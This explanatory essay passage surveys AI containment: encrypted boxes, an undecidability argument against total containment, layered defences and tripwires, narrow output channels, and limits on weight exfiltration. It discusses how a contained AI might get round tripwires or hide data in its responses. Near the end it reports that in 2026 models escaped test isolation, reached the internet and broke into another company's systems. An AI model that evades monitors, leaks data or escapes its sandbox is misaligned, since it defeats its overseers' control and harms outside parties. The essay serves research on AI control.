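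A scheme that handles both addition and multiplication can handle any computation, and Craig Gentry built the first in 2009. Yampolskiy suggested encrypting an AI's important modules in this way, so that the AI could use them but not study them. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) had already proposed encrypting the whole AI. He imagined the owners asking it to design a friendly AI and using their decryption key only on a design that passed an automatic check.

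Running the AI on encrypted numbers deals with many covert channels at once. The host computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the numbers stand for, so nobody can infer what the AI is thinking from the computer's speed or workload. Anything the AI writes in memory looks random to everyone without the key. In Lampson's terms, the encryption also masks channels that the designers haven't listed.

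The encryption doesn't make the final answer any safer. Once the owners decrypt it, they face all the usual dangers of reading and acting on it, and Christiano's scheme needs a reliable test for friendliness, which nobody has. The guards also can't easily watch the AI while it runs, because the encryption hides its activity from them. They could put a monitoring program inside the encryption, but they would then have to decrypt its alarms, which would be another output.

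Encryption would also make computing enormously slower. If it slowed computing by a factor of 10,000, a one-second calculation would take nearly three hours, and a year's work would take 10,000 years.

Unlike the toy example, the full schemes depend on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve in a reasonable time. The designers of an encrypted box have to assume that its cipher will withstand the AI inside, which may understand ciphers better than they do.

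### Can a program decide which programs are harmful?

All of these barriers control how information leaves. A different approach would stop the AI when its actions would be harmful and let it act otherwise. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can do this without error for every possible AI.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose that one could, and call it *H*. A programmer could then write a program *P* that runs *H* on *P*'s own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts. If *H* predicts that *P* will stop, *P* runs for ever, and if *H* predicts that *P* will run for ever, *P* stops. Either way *H* is wrong, so *H* can't exist.

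Now suppose that somebody has a program Harm(*R*, *D*), which always finishes and correctly reports whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program called HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people.

In the first step *T* only computes, cut off from the world, so it harms nobody. The second step begins only if the first one ends. It follows that

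Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true if and only if *T* stops on *I*.

Anyone with the Harm program could therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the Harm program cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and its input may be as complicated as the state of the world. Deciding whether it will do harm is then at least as hard as deciding the same question for every program. They conclude that total containment is impossible.

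Alfonseca and colleagues' mathematics is correct, but it has limited consequences for boxing. They define containment as stopping an AI when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise, so a checker that stops too much also fails. Guards can accept that kind of failure. For example, a cautious checker might simulate a program for a million steps and approve it only if it finishes in that time without reaching HarmHumans(). The checker would reject many slow but harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist, and say that these would leave some positive error rate. In their own mathematical setting, however, the designers can arrange for all the errors to be needless refusals.

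The theorem also applies only to a single method meant to work for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this to mathematics, where no general procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. So the theorem doesn't prevent engineers from proving things about a particular box, as the seL4 team did for a particular kernel.

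Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny abstract computers that run for as long as possible before stopping. The longest-running five-state busy beaver known at the time stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, confirming that no five-state machine runs longer than that before stopping. The result supports both sides, because it shows that people can settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, but that even for machines this small it took decades.

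CSER adds that an AI's designers could build it not to run arbitrary programs. This is reasonable in theory, but AI systems now routinely write and run programs in their work, and one that couldn't would be much less useful.

The proof even depends on a kind of box. In its first step, *T* can be any program, and it harms nobody because it has no contact with the world. Engineers who verify a box try to show that a real machine likewise stays isolated whatever program runs inside. They need to predict what the program will compute only when they decide which of its results to let out.

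That decision would be hard even without the theorem. In the proof, harm is a single labelled procedure, but a real answer does harm through what people do with it, and nobody can fully define that in code. Yampolskiy's survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, yet still describes a consensus among researchers that confinement is "impossible to successfully maintain". Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* also argues that complete control is unattainable, but defines it as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, and a box can be useful without meeting that standard.

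### How much containment for which AI?

Babcock and colleagues describe containment as a tool for testing AIs while researchers work on other ways to make them safe, and don't expect it to be a long-term solution. They distinguish three levels.

| Level | AI it is meant for | Examples | Cost to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Below human level, but perhaps close to a breakthrough | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines | Very little |
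| Medium | Possibly at human level | Outside supervision with regular drills, special hardware, no memory of the researchers between runs | Modest |
| Heavy | Superintelligent | A few shuffled yes/no answers, homomorphic encryption, a very remote data centre | Severe |

Most earlier work dealt with heavy containment, on the assumption that a superintelligence would find any theoretically possible flaw. Light containment wouldn't hold such an AI. It is meant for a laboratory that makes a breakthrough without realising it and needs to contain the AI until somebody notices.

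*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* recommends using several different kinds of layers at every level. Two sandboxes that rely on the same part of the operating system may share a flaw, so a sandbox inside an emulated computer in an air-gapped room is less likely to fail all at once. The AI can attack an outer layer only after it has broken through the inner ones.

Layers protect much better if the AI can't keep its gains. Suppose there are three layers, and each day the AI has a 10% chance of getting through the one it is attacking. If each breach is permanent and the AI gets through at most one layer a day, it needs 30 days on average to get through all three. If the staff detect breaches and restore every layer overnight, it has to get through all three on the same day. With independent chances of 10% each, that takes 1,000 days on average.

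To detect breaches, the designers install tripwires, which shut the AI down if something suspicious happens. A technical tripwire responds to events such as code running where it shouldn't or the AI modifying itself. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AI's thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew how an advanced AI would represent its plans. They wanted designers to keep all tripwires outside the memory the AI can read, so that it couldn't study and work around them.

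People can defeat tripwires too. If a tripwire goes off by mistake every week and a real attempt occurs once in ten years, the staff will see about 520 false alarms for each real one, and they may well have switched the tripwire off before the real attempt comes.

### Layers and few uses

Turchin (2021) borrows the idea of layered defences from nuclear power plant safety engineering. His first level is an AI designed to fail safely. The second limits the AI's abilities, prevents it from improving itself and shuts it down if it crosses a set threshold. The third isolates it from the world, and the fourth is meant to stop an AI that has got out. Leitl proposed something similar to this last level in 2002, when he suggested dividing the internet into secure compartments.

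Turchin collected about 50 measures and argued that many independent ones together would probably contain a human-level AI, but might not contain a superintelligence. The measures should therefore prevent an AI from becoming superintelligent. He suggests there may be a safe operating range in which an AI is clever enough to be useful but not clever enough to break its containment from inside, just as operators keep a reactor's chain reaction going but below a dangerous level.

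Reactor operators can measure the reaction and know the physics that governs it. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so a laboratory has to look for the limits of safe operation by testing, and those limits can change quickly. For example, AI systems have rapidly become better at breaking into simulated company networks without human help. A company network has far more connections than a sealed computer with one terminal, so these tests are weak evidence about a heavy box. They are more worrying for light containment, which relies on software barriers similar to those in company networks.

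Turchin expects any confinement to fail eventually, so he also recommends running a fully capable AI only a limited number of times. If each use has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach, the total risk is about 1% after ten uses and about 39% after 500. A laboratory that follows his advice would save the AI for a few questions important enough to justify the risk, and use weaker systems for everything else.

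## Do developers accept the cost of a narrow channel?

A laboratory that saves its best AI for a few important questions gives up most of what the AI could do for it. Critics of boxing argued early on that less careful competitors would not make the same sacrifice.

### Ten years behind

In the 1998 exchange about Atkins's vault, Yudkowsky said that programs in Java, a language designed with security in mind, ran about ten times slower than programs in C++. He supposed that a sandbox capable of holding a superintelligence might need an interpreter written in Java and running on simulated hardware, which would slow the AI about a thousandfold. Less scrupulous groups would then probably have an AI ten years earlier.

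Making up a thousandfold slowdown takes about ten doublings in computer speed, which is ten years if speed doubles every year and 20 if it doubles every two. Yudkowsky added that keeping the AI off networked computers could slow it by a further factor of thousands or millions. On these figures, a group that boxes its AI protects nobody, because its rivals' unboxed AI would arrive long before its own.

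Developers have avoided this slowdown by isolating the computer a model acts on instead of the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. The model runs elsewhere, at full speed. This kind of sandbox limits what the model's actions can affect, but not what messages the model can send to people.

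Vinge argued more generally in 1993 that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines, so competition would favour the more dangerous ones. He also thought that laws against an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first, because its economic and military advantages were so great.

He was writing about rules built into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and had dismissed physical confinement separately. But his argument largely applies to narrow channels too. A narrow channel doesn't reduce the machine's abilities, but it limits the work customers can get out of it, which is what they pay for. An AI that can book a flight is worth more to most of them than an equally clever one that can only say yes or no.

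Competition might even lead developers to loosen a channel limit sooner than a rule built into the model, because removing the rule may require retraining, whereas an engineer can connect a model to the internet in an afternoon. But a developer can keep the channel narrow for some jobs and wide for others, so caution in one area need not make the whole product worse.

### What ten answers are worth

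An experiment with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models gives some idea of how much less useful a model becomes when it can only communicate through a narrow channel. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had the small model Haiku attempt a problem and then ask the much stronger Opus ten yes/no questions about its solution, such as whether it had approached a certain step correctly. Haiku revised its answer after each reply. As a control, Haiku also followed the same procedure but answered its own questions.

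The table covers problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had failed, from five of the eight sets of problems.

| Problems | Haiku's success after ten answers from Opus | Haiku's success after answering its own questions |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| Geometry | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Short Python programs | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Very hard questions from many fields | 7.9% | 6.5% |

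Across all eight sets, Opus's answers raised Haiku's success rate by an average of only about two percentage points over the control. Most of the improvement came from Haiku having another chance to think. By this measure, a ten-bit channel loses nearly all the help the stronger model could give.

But Haiku's questions may have hurt the result more than the narrow channel did. Haiku asked about its own method. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Haiku could instead have recovered every answer that Opus had found by asking ten questions that each halved the range.

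An operator who asks for a number in a known range therefore loses little by using a narrow channel. Someone who wants a computer program can't search for it this way, because even a short program takes far more than ten bits to specify. In the experiment, Opus's full responses averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, and each token carries up to about 17 bits.

### From text to whole computers

Most of what people want from language models is of the second kind, and developers have widened the models' access step by step. OpenAI experimented with web access before it released ChatGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave versions of GPT-3 a text-only browser with a short list of commands. The model could search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage, go back or stop, and the browser ignored anything else the model wrote.

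WebGPT could read pages written after its training and send out search terms and page requests. It chose links from those on the page but wrote its searches freely. Choosing one of 50 links takes about 5.6 bits, while a 50-character search takes 400 bits at eight bits per character. The browser offered no way to fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to edit Wikipedia could create its own supporting evidence, and that training would probably reinforce this if the model happened to do it.

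Users got answers with references they could check. Human judges preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over answers from the people who had demonstrated the task, and 69% of the time over the highest-voted answers on Reddit.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it exchanged typed text with users and had no web access. Willison's *Misconceptions about large language models* describes users who pasted in a web address and asked for a summary, although ChatGPT couldn't open the page. This text channel resembles the single terminal of the early proposals, but those proposals had one operator following strict procedures, while anyone who opened an account could use ChatGPT.

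In March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced several new channels at once. Until then, the company explained, a language model could only "emit text", and something else had to act on it. With the plugins:

- a browser let ChatGPT read current web pages, so it could discuss that month's Oscars;
- a retrieval tool let it search a user's or company's files, notes and emails, with permission;
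- a code interpreter let it run programs, which early users found helpful for mathematics, data analysis and converting files;
- connections to outside companies let it take actions such as booking a flight or ordering food.

OpenAI kept some of these channels narrow. The browser could only make GET requests, the kind used to fetch a page, and could not submit forms. The company accurately said this would reduce some risks without eliminating them, since some websites change their records in response to a GET request. The code interpreter had no internet access at all. OpenAI acknowledged that this made it less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

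Each of these tools was a separate channel, and its designers could decide what might pass through it. In October 2024 Anthropic instead let a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer as a person does. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, developers could now adapt the model to tools instead of making tools to fit the model. Claude received pictures of the screen and sent back mouse movements, clicks and typing. Users could have it work in ordinary software not adapted for AI. But nobody could list in advance everything it might send, because that depended on the programs on the machine.

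The number of bits is a poor measure of this change. On the 1,024-by-768 screen in Anthropic's 2025 documentation example, a click picks one of 786,432 points. That is about 19.6 bits, slightly less than twenty yes/no answers. But a click on a "buy" button takes effect at once, while a person can think about twenty answers before acting on them.

In the same example, Claude also has a text editor and a command line, which lets it run programs directly. By March 2026 Claude could operate users' own Macs. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it asks permission before it uses a new application, and the user can stop it at any time. The gatekeeper is now the user, who probably wants to get the job done and has not been trained to refuse.

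By then, agents (AI systems that carry out long series of actions on their own) could work on a task for days. OpenAI also deploys systems in which agents delegate work and send messages to one another. This lets users hand over larger jobs, but it also gives each agent a channel to other AIs, and Schroeder de Witt expects strategic leaks in that situation.

### Where narrow channels survive

Developers still restrict access when they train and test models. Anthropic taught Claude to use a computer by training it on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during this training for safety reasons. OpenAI turns off internet access for some of its training and testing tasks, and usually intends to keep its agents isolated from one another.

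These sandboxes guard against accidents and cheating. A model that is still learning may do something harmful by mistake, and a model that can look up the answers to a test hasn't shown that it can work them out. The restrictions usually end when the developer releases the model, and the early advocates also intended to open the box after a trial. But they expected to learn first whether the AI was safe outside it, while modern developers test for a range of specific dangers and then release the model with safeguards and monitoring.

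Another narrow channel protects a model's weights (its parameters). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. The controls included preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the computers that hold the weights.

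Limiting how fast data can leave a network works because model weights are very large. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours at a billion bits a second, but would need about six months at a million, which would give security staff time to notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish before being detected. The limits would also hinder a model that tried to copy its own weights out.

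The limit can't be lower than the rate at which the company sends out legitimate answers. Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose compressing the answers. They asked a model for a shorter version of its response and then compressed the text, which reduced the response to about 3% of its original size. If a company's answers take up 100 million bits a second, a thief who took over the whole channel would need less than two days to copy the trillion-parameter model. If the company compressed its answers to 3% and lowered the limit to match, the theft would take about two months.

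The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) goes further and recommends limits enforced in hardware, which would hold even if nobody noticed the attempted theft. It describes a secure enclave, a closely guarded part of the network, that holds both the weights and the systems that exchange a lot of data with the model. The enclave might release the model's conclusions without its reasoning. In one suggested arrangement, it releases high-level plans for experiments, and less capable models outside carry them out.

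This setup looks much like an AI box, with a powerful model inside and a narrow channel to weaker ones outside, but its bandwidth limit is meant to keep the model's weights from leaving. A plan is the kind of output that Brown warned about in 1998, and at a million bits per second, a 9,600-bit persuasive message leaves the enclave in about a hundredth of a second.

Small secrets can escape in the same way. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a method for detecting stolen data hidden in a server's responses. The check can run after every response while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. But some leaks of only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token and 400 tokens per response, that is 3,000 bits, which is a negligible part of the weights but enough for more than fifty 56-bit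 keys. No check can close the channel completely, because a server has to send responses to be useful.

### Did anyone seriously try boxing?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think developers never seriously tried to keep AI boxed. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they recall sceptics saying fifteen years earlier that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. They now find the idea of a boxed AI "rather quaint", because companies work hard to connect their models to the internet, let them run programs, and give them access to people's emails, photos and calendars. Wider access makes the models more useful and more profitable. If one company held back, they argue, a more reckless one would control the future.

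They also doubt that a serious attempt would have worked, for much the same reason as Brown. They argue that if the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and she builds inventions of its design that she doesn't fully understand, then it is acting on the world through her. Like Brown's argument, this one is too sweeping for questions with checkable answers, but it does apply to most of the new technology that companies hope to get from AI.

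The history of web access partly supports the argument about competition. Facebook's researchers had connected a language model to a search engine some months before OpenAI published WebGPT, so OpenAI couldn't have prevented the practice by abstaining. Users had also asked for plugins since the launch of ChatGPT, and outside developers were already experimenting with similar connections. But this doesn't show that a cautious company would have failed, since ChatGPT attracted an enormous number of users while it could still only write text.

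The computer scientist Stuart Russell recommended a much narrower interface in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. If people knew that superintelligence was only a decade away, he wrote, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers, rather than a general-purpose agent. He thought some danger would remain, because an oracle might still have an incentive to escape to gain computing power or control the questions it received.

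Companies have built general-purpose agents instead. A developer who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive within ten years has nearly as much reason for caution as one who is certain. This weakens the reply companies could make that Russell's condition never applied because nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive.

Another explanation developers have given is that their models weren't yet capable enough for wide access to be very dangerous. Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low because it seemed far from able to get around the limits of its browser. They added that developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models web access, even during training.

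Anthropic made a similar case for computer use in 2024. On one test of computer skills, Claude scored 14.9%, compared with 70% to 75% for people. The company judged that the model didn't need stronger safeguards than it already had. It thought it was probably better to introduce the ability then, and deal with any safety problems before the stakes were too high, than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

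Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's developers, argued in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that moderate restrictions add little safety, because the more capable an AI is, the less access it needs to do harm. Severe restrictions could add more, he argued, but they make research much harder. Christiano, who had suggested the WebGPT project, said in an online discussion that he would rather have less intelligent models with more access than highly intelligent models with little. He thought that intelligence was the greater danger, and that developers who restrict a model's access have to make it more intelligent to get the same work out of it.

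A critic in that discussion drew the opposite conclusion from Hilton's argument. The critic argued that if a capable AI can do great harm with very little access, developers should restrict its access severely, however inconvenient that is. The critic also thought moderate limits help, because they make it harder for an AI to build an accurate picture of the world or learn to manipulate people.

Christiano's argument is strong when developers can choose a less intelligent model with more access. In practice, companies have increased both intelligence and access, so the value of their early, relatively safe experience depends on whether they use it to restrict access once their models become dangerous.

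In 2024, Anthropic warned that computer use might worsen the risks from models that needed its next level of safeguards, ASL-3. Seven months later it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards as a precaution, because it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. It tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But its 2025 documentation still offered computer use with the Claude 4 models. This was consistent with its earlier reasoning, since it had introduced computer use early to prepare for such models and had not promised to withdraw it.

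OpenAI did restrict access after July 2026, when its models got around controls that isolated them during security tests, gained internet access and broke into another company's systems. It announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and further controls on access to model weights across its research infrastructure. Nakano and colleagues had wanted a higher burden of proof before developers gave more capable models web access, but these models gained it without OpenAI's permission.
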